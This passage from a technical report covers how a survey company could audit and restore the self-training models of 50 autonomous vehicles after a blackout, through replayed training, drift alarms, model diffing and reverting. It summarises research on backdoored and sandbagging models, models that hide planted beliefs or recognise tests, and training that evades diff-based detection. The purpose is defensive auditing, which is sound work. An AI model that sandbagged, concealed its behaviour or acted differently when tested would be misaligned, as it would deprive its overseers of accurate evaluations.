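A tolerance also gives a cheat room to hide a small change in every step. Xia and colleagues therefore require the repeated training to match bit for bit. They repeated 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using software that makes the arithmetic repeatable, and every step matched. The software made training a 7-billion-weight model 13 to 50 per cent slower, depending on the length of the texts, while hashing and recording added less than 1 per cent. An exact match also requires the same type of processor and the same software version, so the survey company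 should keep a few spare vehicle computers and not change their software.

To test the method, the team put three faults into a run of 100 steps: a false error figure, a false figure for the size of an update, and an update that the training skipped. An audit of ten random steps caught the false update size. The log listed it as zero, but repeating the training gave 0.085. Targeted checks caught the other two faults. The random audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

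Xia and colleagues also tried to shorten the audit by focusing on steps that looked unusual in the log. This cut the audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests where some steps had used too high a learning rate. When the fault was skipped updates, which did not look unusual, the audit took 38 per cent longer than when steps were chosen at random. The team used its knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor could not do.

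The survey company doesn't have to choose, because its vehicles train so little. Each vehicle takes 500 steps in 60 days, for a fleet total of 25,000. Xia and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model took about 3.5 seconds for a step of 32 examples, so one processor of the kind they used could repeat the fleet's training in about a day. A vehicle's computer would probably be slower, but the company could run several of them at once.

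If training could be repeated exactly, the company would also not need to store every version. It could recreate all 3,000 from the approved version and the recorded data and settings. But a single wrong bit would corrupt every later version, so each vehicle should still save a checkpoint every few nights.

### Checking steps as they happen

If the company repeats the training only after the vehicles return, a faulty model may already have guided a vehicle for weeks. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the training computer repeat some of its steps immediately. Before each step, the system records fingerprints of the weights, the training state and the data. Afterwards it records the new weights and state. It then uses a random number calculated from these entries to decide whether to repeat the step, so nobody can know in advance which steps are safe to tamper with. The system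 then signs the record and replaces the signing key, much as in Schneier and Kelsey's design.

Processing every weight in full at every step would be slow, so the system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the much smaller result, called a *sketch*. Changing only a few weights always alters the sketch. Changing many weights may not, but comparing a randomly chosen weight when the system repeats the step is more likely to catch such a change.

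Training a model of 2 billion weights split between two processors took up to 1.19 times as long and used up to 1.11 times as much memory. The system limited these increases partly by copying data while the processors were exchanging results, so the increases might be larger on a vehicle with one processor.

Liu and Sharma repeated only 1 per cent of training steps. Over a long run, this detected almost every attempt to add enough undeclared data to poison a model. A survey vehicle takes only about eight steps a night, so even if every check worked perfectly, undeclared data used on a single night would have a 92 per cent chance (0.99⁸) of going undetected. The vehicle should repeat every step. This would roughly double its training time, which is acceptable because a night's training is so short.

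The version Liu and Sharma tested relies on a checking program that runs on the trainer's own computer, with its code disguised to make tampering difficult. An AI agent running Kimi K3 spent eight hours trying to forge a record and failed, but the team did not do a full professional security audit. A trainer could also restart a run until the random checks happened to miss the bad steps. To prevent this, the verifier registers each attempt. It can't do that during a blackout, so a vehicle would need a counter in its security chip instead.

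### An alarm that adds up small changes

Repeating a training step shows whether it followed the rules, but not how much it changed the model. Nagaraj measures this change after each update as the KL divergence between the old and new versions' answers on a reference set. The system writes a log entry only when the changes since the last entry add up to more than a set amount. Each entry contains a hash, the time and four summary figures. In a simulation of 500 updates to a tiny classifier, a frozen model produced no entries, a slow learner 29 and a fast learner 128.

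Logging only when certain events occur saves bandwidth when a developer is receiving the entries. A survey vehicle has room for an entry every night and should write one, because a missing entry doesn't prove that no event occurred that night. The vehicle could still use such events to decide when to save a full checkpoint.

The same measurements can drive an alarm known as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It subtracts an allowance κ for normal learning from each night's change and adds up what is left:

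C₀ = 0

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + δₜ − κ)

The alarm goes off when C reaches a threshold. Suppose the allowance is 0.002, the threshold is 0.03 and the model changes by 0.005 every night. C then grows by 0.003 a night.

| Night | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.030 |

On the tenth night the vehicle freezes its training. A limit of 0.01 on each night's change would never have stopped the training. A night without any change lowers the total by 0.002, but the total cannot fall below zero, so two weeks without change do not offset a burst of change later.

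In Nagaraj's scheme, crossing a lower threshold triggers 24 hours of testing, and crossing a higher one requires a person's approval. When nobody can be reached, freezing is the sensible substitute for approval. The company would have to set the allowance and threshold from rehearsals on the ground. Nagaraj set the allowance so that 95 per cent of normal changes fell below it, and had no false alarms in 150 normal runs of 5,000 steps. When a hidden drift began, the alarm went off after seven steps at the slowest rate of drift and immediately at the fastest. These tests used a classifier with only 24 weights, so a language model might give very different results.

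If the model changes by the same amount every night and that amount is below the allowance, say 0.0015, C stays at zero for the whole blackout. But if every change goes in the same direction, the divergence from the approved version grows roughly with the square of the number of nights, like the forgetting calculated earlier. After ten nights it is about 10² × 0.0015, or 0.15, roughly two thirds of the figure in the refusal example at the start. The vehicle therefore still needs a direct limit on the model's divergence from the approved version. Even with both limits, some drift will go undetected, as Nagaraj proves for any test of finite precision.

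### A faithful record of a bad lesson

Suppose a vehicle's tilt sensor sticks on day 5 and reports every slope as gentle, and the vehicle trains on those readings for the rest of the mission. The model learns to drive onto steep slopes, even though every hash matches, every tag is valid, the attestations name the approved software, and rerunning the training reproduces the result bit for bit.

A perfect record shows what happened during training, but not whether the resulting model is safe. Xia and colleagues say that passing their audit does not establish a model's quality, and they exclude from its scope harmful data that the trainer openly declared. The company therefore still has to test how each returning model behaves.

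The record is most useful for finding the cause once something has gone wrong. If the vehicle had an accident on day 44, the company can recreate the version that was driving and give it the same inputs. It can then estimate which recordings led to the decision, using a method called TracInCP that Chen and colleagues build into their logs. With ℓ for the model's error and θ_c for the weights at checkpoint c,

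influence = Σ ∇ℓ(θ_c, decision) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, example)

where the sum runs over the saved checkpoints. Each term compares the direction in which a training example pushes the weights with the direction that would make the decision more likely. A large positive total suggests that the example encouraged the decision.

If the highest totals all come from recordings made after day 5, the company has good reason to inspect the tilt sensor. It can also search the other 49 records for similar readings before testing any of those models.

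## Experiments in finding what changed when contact returns

The company may find a stuck tilt sensor from the records, but a model can also change in ways that its training data doesn't suggest. Each returning model therefore needs a reconnection check before it drives again, and it makes sense to start with the steps that take the least work. The company confirms that the weights and logs are genuine, runs the reference set on all 50 copies, compares each copy's internal workings with the approved version's, and then examines the most suspicious copies closely.

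The company first verifies the logs and checks that the returned weights match the last fingerprint in the chain. It then copies the weights and the vehicle's notes to its own computers and tests them there. It is harder to tell whether the model has changed, because an unchanged model can also give different answers by chance.

### How small a change can a test detect?

Suppose the approved version refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and a returning copy refuses 91. The copy may have drifted, but two runs of the same model could easily differ by that much, because language models choose their words partly at random.

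In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, published in October, Kaplan (2026) checks a drift test for consistency, compares it against known cases, and states its precision. The test has three parts. Thirty questions ask whether a model would decline resources, access or influence that its task does not require ("self-interest"). Another 30 ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question in these two parts comes in six wordings. The third part consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, bringing the total to 395 prompts. A second language model sorts the replies into categories, and drift is the difference between two models' percentages of acceptable replies.

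To check the test, Kaplan had each of 40 model versions answer every question twice, so the true difference between the two runs was zero. On self-interest, the measured differences were typically about 3 percentage points in either direction and averaged 0.6. Two of the 40 differences looked statistically significant, the number expected by chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

The smallest drift the test can detect at least four times out of five is 2.8 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the random error in a comparison. A result must exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true drift were exactly that large, random error would push the result below the threshold half the time, so the drift must be 0.84 standard errors larger to be detected four times out of five.

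The smallest detectable drift on self-interest was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers. It was 6.5 to 8 points with reasoning switched off, and 8 to 11 for Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning phase. The test measured refusals much less precisely because it included only 35 harmful requests, and it could miss a fall of 11 to 23 points. A company worried mainly about refusals would need more harmful requests. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

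Asking more questions helps more than using a better judge, because the judging model caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. The judge's consistent mistakes also tend to cancel out, since it makes them about both models, unless a mistake hides the change itself.

Kaplan incidentally found that the same unmodified model scored up to 3 points differently on different server instances, so the company should test all 50 copies and the approved version on one machine. Kaplan also found, in a preliminary run, that harmful training lowered the self-interest score by about 18 points but barely changed the average across seven kinds of question, so the company should set a separate limit for each kind of behaviour.

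### Reasoning can keep a change out of the answers

Kaplan produced drift of known strength by fine-tuning copies of the Qwen model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice but keeping the amount of training the same. The table shows self-interest drift in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The last row, explained below, shows how far each copy's internal state had moved, as a percentage of the movement in the copy trained entirely on harmful advice.

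| Share of harmful advice | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Internal reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

One copy of the model, trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice, looked unaffected when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same copy's share of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower. On medical questions held back from training, it gave harmful advice 2 per cent of the time with reasoning and 42 per cent of the time without.

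A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run, the drift at 75 per cent harmful advice was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though Kaplan's software usually cut the reasoning off before the model had finished. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide some of the drift, but that result is less certain.

The model's reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, and more often when all the medical advice in the training examples was harmful. The model therefore did not appear to be planning harm in its reasoning and then giving acceptable answers. Kaplan suggests that the original safety training may regain influence when the model reasons before answering. Another possible explanation is that the medical examples contained no written reasoning, so training on them mainly changed how the model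 answers directly.

If the second explanation is right, a vehicle's training data matters, though nobody has tested this. Training on bare decisions ("take the northern route") could produce a change that is hidden when the model reasons before answering, while training on complete records that include the model's reasoning might change both kinds of answer.

The practical rule is to run the whole test twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off, and to require a pass both times. The run with reasoning off is realistic because a vehicle might shorten its model's reasoning to save battery power or to decide quickly on a slope, and it would then be using the setting in which the drift appeared. Asking each prompt twice in each setting takes 1,580 replies per copy and 79,000 for the fleet.

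### Two comparisons for every copy

Kaplan measured drift against a copy trained on correct advice because any fine-tuning can change a model. This control itself refused harmful requests less often than the original model, by 19 points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off.

The survey company needs to compare a returning copy with both the approved version and healthy copies that trained for equally long on the ground. The first comparison shows the total change, including any lost refusals, which are a problem whatever caused them. The second shows whether the vehicle's experience changed the copy in unusual ways. The ten practice copies suggested earlier, five with different seeds and five trained on recordings from different regions, could serve as the healthy copies if they pass their own tests.

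The controls are even more important for measurements inside the model. A model's *activations* are the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. Kaplan used published software that finds a direction in these numbers separating one kind of reply, such as power-seeking ones, from others, and measures how far a model has moved along it. The last row of the table gives this measurement, taken with reasoning switched off. It rose steadily with the share of harmful advice, including where the answers after reasoning showed no change.

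However, training on correct advice alone also shifted the reading, without making the model behave worse on self-interest. That shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from fully harmful advice. A company that compared returning vehicles only with the approved version would probably see an alarming reading on all 50 vehicles.

Kaplan's prompts also looked like tests, and two judging models rated them 6 out of 7 on average for this. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, which is reassuring about accidental drift, but a model that deliberately behaved well when tested could still pass. The company can partly address this by using its logs to replay situations the vehicles actually met, mixed with altered versions in which the right decision is to stop. These would be harder to recognise as tests.

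### Comparing two models from the inside

A set of questions can reveal only the changes that someone thought to ask about. In *model diffing*, researchers instead compare the activations, outputs or weights of two versions of a model to try to work out what training added.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference at each position j in the middle layer:

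δⱼ = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original)

Averaging the differences across many texts tends to cancel those that depend on a particular text and leave any shift that is present everywhere. The team converted this shift into words and also added an amplified version of it to the model's activations as it wrote. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the shift amplified, it wrote about coffee for cats.

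The team then gave these clues to an AI agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to find out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. The agent could also put five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the broad aim in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for the best agent without the clues, which could use 50 prompts. Precise descriptions were rarer, at 30 per cent with the clues and 1 per cent without them.

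*Diff Mining*, from August 2026, needs only a model's outputs. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, calculate for each token v

Δ(v) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original

at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then count how often each token appears in the lists. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, chance alone would put a given token in about 20 lists. One that appears in thousands probably has something to do with the training, even if it never comes close to being the model's actual next word.

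Kocher and colleagues tried this on a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward, and then to conceal them. A single pass found words connected with at least a third of the beliefs. For instance, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the beliefs was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate. A belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the team used Spanish or multilingual text, and one about probabilities only when they used maths problems. The survey company should therefore use its own logs as well as web pages, and include logs from bad weather and breakdowns.

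The third approach subtracts the weights themselves. A change ΔW to a grid of weights can be written as a sum of simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where vᵢ is a pattern that the grid now responds to, uᵢ is what it adds to the model's internal state in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. An investigator converts the strongest uᵢ into words. A vehicle that trained one LoRA adapter of rank 8 makes this easy, because each grid's change has at most eight parts.

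In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran all three approaches in November on the same models, versions of Qwen3.5-4B that they had trained to have backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a particular kind of prompt triggers). Their best weight method, which accounts for how later layers transform a signal before it reaches the output, ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

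Diff Mining did as well as any other method on backdoored models that had not been trained to evade detection. Comparing outputs and activations revealed much less when training had also kept the model close to the original on ordinary prompts. Comparing weights still mostly worked in that case but failed against other forms of concealment, and no method worked in every case. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and found by comparison that two apparent detections were false.

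The company has both sets of weights, so it can run all three. Unintended drift is unlikely to be disguised, and Diff Mining would be a reasonable first choice for finding it. If an intruder may have tampered with a vehicle, the company should add the weight comparison.

Other tools may make the results easier to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method for comparing one model with several others at once, using a shared list of 65,536 features. The paper uses four reference models. A comparison with four, or with 49, could show which vehicle's model differs from the rest.

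### Sixty nights are harder to read than one lesson

Most of the models in these experiments had learned one thing, which Minder and colleagues think is why the traces were so clear. If every training example is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its error by shifting towards cakes whatever it reads, even an unrelated web page. When the team removed this shift from three fine-tuned models, all three got worse at predicting their training texts, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

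Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, even at one part unrelated text to ten parts training text. With equal parts, no agent's average grade was above the level for naming the general topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the activation method in every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training text, but it was also used on a model that had been trained mainly on one thing.

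A vehicle's 60 nights fall somewhere in between. All its recordings concern routes and instruments, so words such as "slope" and "gravel" will probably top every vehicle's list. Words related to a habit learned from a few strange days may rank far lower. The control copies help here too, because the company can ignore the words that also rank high in healthy practice copies and read what is left.

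Replaying old refusals seemed the best available protection against losing them, but it also adds varied material to the training, which would make the traces fainter. The protection is worth having anyway, because the company can look up what a model trained on in the vehicle's record, whereas the laboratory agents had to guess. The company needs to know how the training changed the model's behaviour, but most of these experiments gave agents credit for naming the subject of the training.

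### Which ten vehicles to examine

Suppose five of the 50 copies have drifted badly, and the company can afford to examine ten closely. If it picks the ten at random, the chance that it misses all five is

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × (37/47) × (36/46) ≈ 0.31

The first factor is the chance that the first bad copy is among the 40 that nobody examines. If it is, the second bad copy has a 39 in 49 chance of also being unexamined, and so on. The table gives the chance of missing every bad copy in other cases, assuming that a close examination always recognises a bad copy.

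| Copies examined at random | 1 bad copy | 5 bad copies | 10 bad copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 58% | 31% |
| 10 | 80% | 31% | 8% |
| 22 | 56% | 5% | 0.1% |

To bring the risk of missing every bad copy below 5 per cent, the company would have to examine 22 copies if five were bad and 48 if only one was. Examining ten at random would find only one of five bad copies on average, but finding one would be reason enough to examine the rest.

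Screening every copy with a small amount of computation before choosing the ten improves the odds of including copies that have changed. Diff Mining reads 30,000 tokens per copy. If each of a night's 267 training examples has about 500 tokens, that is less than a quarter of the text in one night's training. The company can combine the result with the refusal rate, the divergence from the approved version, the number of changed decisions from the leakage test, and the share of questions on which the model runs out of tokens before it answers. Kaplan's original model almost never ran out, but a copy fine-tuned on correct advice did so at least once on 30 per cent of the prompts. This share can be measured without a judge, but it shows only that a model has changed, not how.

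The company can use the practice copies' scores to set the threshold for a suspicious score. If it flags any vehicle that scores worse than all ten healthy practice copies, a healthy vehicle with similar experience has a one in 11 chance of being flagged. Among 45 such vehicles, about four would be false alarms. Healthy vehicles that went through unfamiliar terrain would probably cause more.

Suppose the screening also flags a bad copy 80 per cent of the time. On average it then flags four of the five bad copies, and the company has about eight vehicles to examine, fewer than the ten it has capacity for. If the screening's errors are independent, the chance that all five bad copies escape falls from 31 per cent to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent, but the chance that it flags all five is still only 33 per cent. Screening of this quality is therefore good at revealing that the fleet has a problem,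 but a vehicle that passes may still have a bad copy.

Even poor screening can beat random choice. Ten copies picked at random will include a given bad copy one time in five, so a score is an improvement if it ranks bad copies among the ten worst more often than that.

The assumption of independent errors is the weak point. If all five vehicles learned the same bad habit from the same faulty type of sensor, and the screening cannot detect that habit, it will miss all five. In the worst case, the chance of missing all five would be 20 per cent, not 0.03 per cent. Using several different screening measures reduces this risk, as does keeping two of the ten examinations for vehicles picked at random from those that passed. If the screening had missed all five, those two examinations would find at least one of them about 21 per cent of the time.

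### What close examination has found so far

Exercises in which one team plants a behaviour and another looks for it suggest that an expert who examines a bad copy does not always recognise it, contrary to the assumption in the arithmetic.

The 52 false beliefs about graders come from an exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. Three of four teams uncovered the model's hidden objective. The fourth, which had access to neither the weights nor the training data, did not. According to Kocher and colleagues, even tens of hours of researchers' work did not guarantee success. At 40 hours per copy, examining the copies in all 50 vehicles would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

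Investigators did worse in a second exercise, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). They received five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on certain tasks. The investigators had to determine which models sandbagged and on which tests, and they classified one of the five correctly.

If a close examination recognises a bad copy only half the time, the chance that examining ten random copies will miss all five bad ones rises from 31 to 58 per cent. The planted behaviours were probably harder to find than accidental drift would be, because their makers had tried to hide them. But the investigators knew there was something to find.

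AI agents can do some of this work. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 language models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as excessive deference to the user, which the models do not disclose when asked. Some tools that did well when tested on their own did not help an agent investigate these models. The agent did best with tools that use other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, although tools that examine its internals sometimes helped. The agent also had more success with models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents than with those that had learned it from demonstrations. A vehicle that trains on its own successful journeys is learning from demonstrations, so the less favourable results probably apply to it.

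A difference in tasks may explain why these findings seem to conflict with the 91 per cent that Minder and colleagues achieved by examining the model's internals. Their agent mostly had to name the subject of narrow training, while the task in *AuditBench* is to work out what a model will do. The survey company's task is closer to the one in *AuditBench*, so its examiners should spend much of their time trying varied prompts, starting from whatever the screening found.

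One tool for examining a model's internals is aimed at models that behave differently when tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, so the pair does well only if the description captures the information in the activation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. On an auditing benchmark, agents with this tool did better than those without it, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the training data.

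In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could pay off within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example.

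A small company is unlikely to have better tools than Anthropic, so it should test how good its examinations are. It can train a few extra copies with known faults, such as a tendency to ignore steep slopes, and mix them with the returning 50 without telling the examiners which they are. Finding five out of five would be encouraging but weak evidence, because examiners who recognise only 55 per cent of bad copies would do this one time in 20. The examiners would have to find 29 out of 29 to show with 95 per cent confidence that they recognise at least 90 per cent of bad copies.

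## Restoring an earlier version and merging what copies learned

After the examiners finish, the company must decide what each vehicle will run next. It can keep the returned copy, restore one of that copy's earlier checkpoints, or restore the approved version. It can also set the returned weights aside and train one new version centrally, using only the recordings. If several copies learned something useful, it might merge them instead.

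Keeping a copy makes sense if it passed every check and its terrain differs from the others'. If the company kept all 50, it would have to test 50 models after every later change. If a copy went wrong on a known night, the company can restore a checkpoint from before that night. If nobody can tell when or why a copy changed, restoring the approved version is safest because only that version has a full set of test results.

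### Taking an adapter off

Restoring an earlier version requires having saved it. The earlier storage estimate of 98 megabytes a night for an adapter included the training state, which a vehicle needs only to continue training. To run an old version, it needs only the adapter's roughly 8 million numbers, which take up about 16 megabytes.

| What the company saves | Each night's version | Approved version and 60 nights, one vehicle | Approved version and all 3,000 others |
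|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters for one shared model | 16 MB | 15 GB | 63 GB |
| All the weights every time | 14 GB | 854 GB | 42 TB |

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller adapter, trained for a model with 8 billion weights. It contains 3.41 million numbers and takes up about 7 megabytes. To return to the approved version, a vehicle runs the original model without an adapter.

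*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. Removing the whole adapter brought the KL divergence from the original model below one millionth. Changing the main weights directly left divergences of at least 0.17 in the smaller model and 0.36 in the larger one, because the experiment kept no copy of the original weights. Reloading a saved copy would have been just as exact as removing the adapter. Removing only part of an adapter gave erratic results, with divergences from 0.002 to 18.6, so a vehicle should remove all of it or none.

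The adapter also has to stay separate from the main weights. If a vehicle adds it to them to run faster, subtracting it later may not restore them exactly, because computers round each sum. *In-Cell Learning* uses rounding to make exact restoration possible. Developers often shrink a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values. The method lets training move a weight only within the interval that rounds to the same value, so rounding the updated weights again reproduces the released file bit for bit. This worked for all 24 billion weights subject to this limit in a model of 27 billion. But each update uses up some of the room within these intervals, and a long sequence of updates could absorb only about two to three times as much as the first, so 60 nights of training would probably exhaust the room.

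A model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), a proposal for language models with replaceable external memories, lists other parts that must match, including the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the memory, the search index and the rules for choosing words. Restoring an old memory does not undo changes to the weights. A useful checkpoint therefore includes the adapter, the notes and the settings from the same night.

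### One bad lesson among sixty

Suppose the records show that a vehicle learned from a faulty sensor on one night and from good data on all the others. Subtracting that night's change and keeping the rest can fail. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and each night's training moves it halfway towards the value that best fits that night's recordings. That value is 4 for good recordings and −8 for the faulty ones.

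| | Start | Night 1 (faulty) | Night 2 | Night 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The same nights without the faulty data | 8 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The faulty night changed the weight by −8. Subtracting that change at the end gives 11, which is further from the correct 5 than the uncorrected 3. The updates on nights 2 and 3 had already repaired some of the damage, so the subtraction corrects that part twice.

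The same difficulty arises when a server merges contributions from many devices. *FedTrident* (2026), a paper on classifying road conditions, explains that excluding a bad contributor does not remove its influence, because each shared model shaped later training. The paper's remedy is to subtract the contributor's accumulated changes, which removes the influence only approximately. According to *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), retraining without the contributor takes too many resources to be practical in such systems, and other methods either need a complete stored history or leave some of the harm behind. The paper's own method builds updates that counteract the bad ones, and it removed their effects within two to ten rounds. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes how to recover a model from saved snapshots and past contributions.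 If the server detects a bad contributor very early in training, it has to use a modified formula because it lacks the earlier reference values needed for the usual estimate.

Researchers have developed many ways to make a language model "unlearn" chosen material, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that these methods remain fragile and investigates how further training can bring the material back. If a vehicle's model trains every night, each session could restore what was removed.

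Unlike most of these servers, the survey company has both a clean starting point and the recordings. To correct for the tilt sensor that stuck on day 5, it can load the checkpoint from night 4, delete the false readings and repeat the other 56 nights of training. That is about 467 training steps, or less than half an hour at the 3.5 seconds a step in the replay experiments described earlier. The retrained model will still differ somewhat from one trained on a healthy vehicle, because the faulty model set the later routes, which determined what the vehicle recorded.

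### A working copy and a committed copy

A vehicle would need fewer repairs if a night's training did not take effect automatically. *SoftModel* (Xie, 2026) describes a prototype from August that works this way. Its models are tiny, often only kilobytes, and each learns one narrow kind of judgement. A general language model operates them through a set of commands.

Each model has a working state, which training can change freely, and a committed version, which answers requests. The operator can ask the software to commit the working state, which takes three steps:

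1. It scores the committed version afresh on the most recent examples in a held-out set with known answers.
2. It scores the working state on the same examples.
3. It replaces the committed version only if the working state scored strictly higher.

The software logs each adoption with both scores, and it also logs refusals. The operator can also discard the working state or roll back to any earlier version in this recorded *lineage*. In ten test runs with only worthless candidates, the software adopted none.

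Every version keeps its own store of training data, and each new candidate trains from scratch on one of these stores. A complete rebuild uses only real data, because the old model's outputs would pass on its errors. Training from scratch is practical for a model of a few thousand weights but not for a vehicle's language model, which could at most rebuild its adapter.

The design guarantees only that each adopted version beat its predecessor on the examples used that day, which can happen by luck. Suppose the committed version answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and a worse candidate 78 per cent. On 100 questions, if their mistakes are unrelated, the worse one scores higher about a third of the time. Xie acknowledges the problem and suggests requiring a minimum margin and limiting how often candidates can try the same questions, but leaves both to the operator. The design also depends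 on an honest operator, because whoever supplies the held-out examples can corrupt the test. A rollback needs no test, so an operator can activate any earlier version, however unsuitable.

### Judging by recent data

The prototype scores versions only on recent examples because including older ones can prevent adaptation. Suppose conditions have changed, and half the held-out examples come from before the change and half from after. If the committed version gets only the old half right and an adapted candidate gets only the new half right, their scores tie. A rule that requires a strictly higher score would block adaptation forever.

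However, old requirements can lapse. If a vehicle has spent six weeks on dry ground, its last few hundred examples contain no ice, so a candidate that no longer halts on ice but drives slightly better on gravel would win the comparison. Xie accepts this kind of forgetting as a logged policy and does not claim to limit how much is lost. A log would not prevent an accident on ice, though it would help the company explain one.

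Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes using a different comparison for each purpose. A candidate must satisfy

gain on at least one main goal, compared with the current version ≥ δ

change in every protected ability, compared with a fixed reference version ≥ −ε

where δ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε the largest acceptable loss. It must also pass mandatory checks, such as limits on permissions, which no score can offset. For the fleet, recent journeys would supply the main goal, while halting on ice and refusing dangerous requests would be protected abilities with the approved version as their reference.

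This protection takes a lot of testing. With the statistical bound Lonkar uses, ruling out a five-point loss in one ability takes about 2,400 paired tests, even if the measured loss is zero. If the permitted error has to cover 60 nights, it takes about 5,700 tests a night. Counting changed decisions, as described earlier, takes far fewer tests. Lonkar checked the statistics in a simulation but did not try the scheme on a real agent.

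### Reverting with nobody to ask

During the blackout the vehicle has to decide for itself when to revert. A failed test, a drift alarm or a weight file with the wrong fingerprint is a clear reason to do so. A model's failures in its daily work are harder to detect, because the vehicle often has no correct answers to check the model's output against.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, studied this in image classifiers that train on their own guesses as image quality changes. Errors can build up until such a classifier gives the same few answers to everything. To detect this without labels, the team calculates

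C = Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the classifier's overall probability for answer c across a batch of images. With two equally common answers, C is −0.69, and it rises towards zero as one answer takes over. When C exceeds its own running average, the software resets the layers nearest the output to their original weights. The further C is above the average, the more layers it resets.

The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly with one adaptation method on three long sequences.

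| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, no adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| Adaptation without resets | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| Full reset at fixed intervals | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| Partial reset when C is high | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |

On the hard sequence, adapting without resets was worse than not adapting. The method in the last row also tries to recover useful knowledge after a reset, but the partial resets mattered most. With a stronger adaptation method, replacing partial resets with full ones lowered accuracy on hard sequences from 21.4 to 16.0 per cent.

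False alarms did no harm in these experiments, and a lower threshold that caused more of them raised accuracy. They might do harm in a vehicle, because the classifiers adapted again with every batch, whereas a vehicle that trains once a night might need weeks to recover what a full reset discarded. The version it returns to may also be a poor fit for its surroundings. On the hard sequence, a full reset brought back a classifier that was right 1.3 per cent of the time. C would also not detect a loss of refusals, because a model can become less cautious while its everyday answers stay varied.

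The vehicle should first stop training, which changes nothing else, and then look for the latest saved version that passes both the fixed safety tests and a test on recordings from the past few days. If a fault persists once it has appeared, the vehicle can find the last good version among 60 in six tests by repeatedly halving the range. It should return to the approved version if no later one passes. If the approved version also does badly in the present conditions, the vehicle needs a cautious fallback, such as driving slowly along a route it has already travelled.

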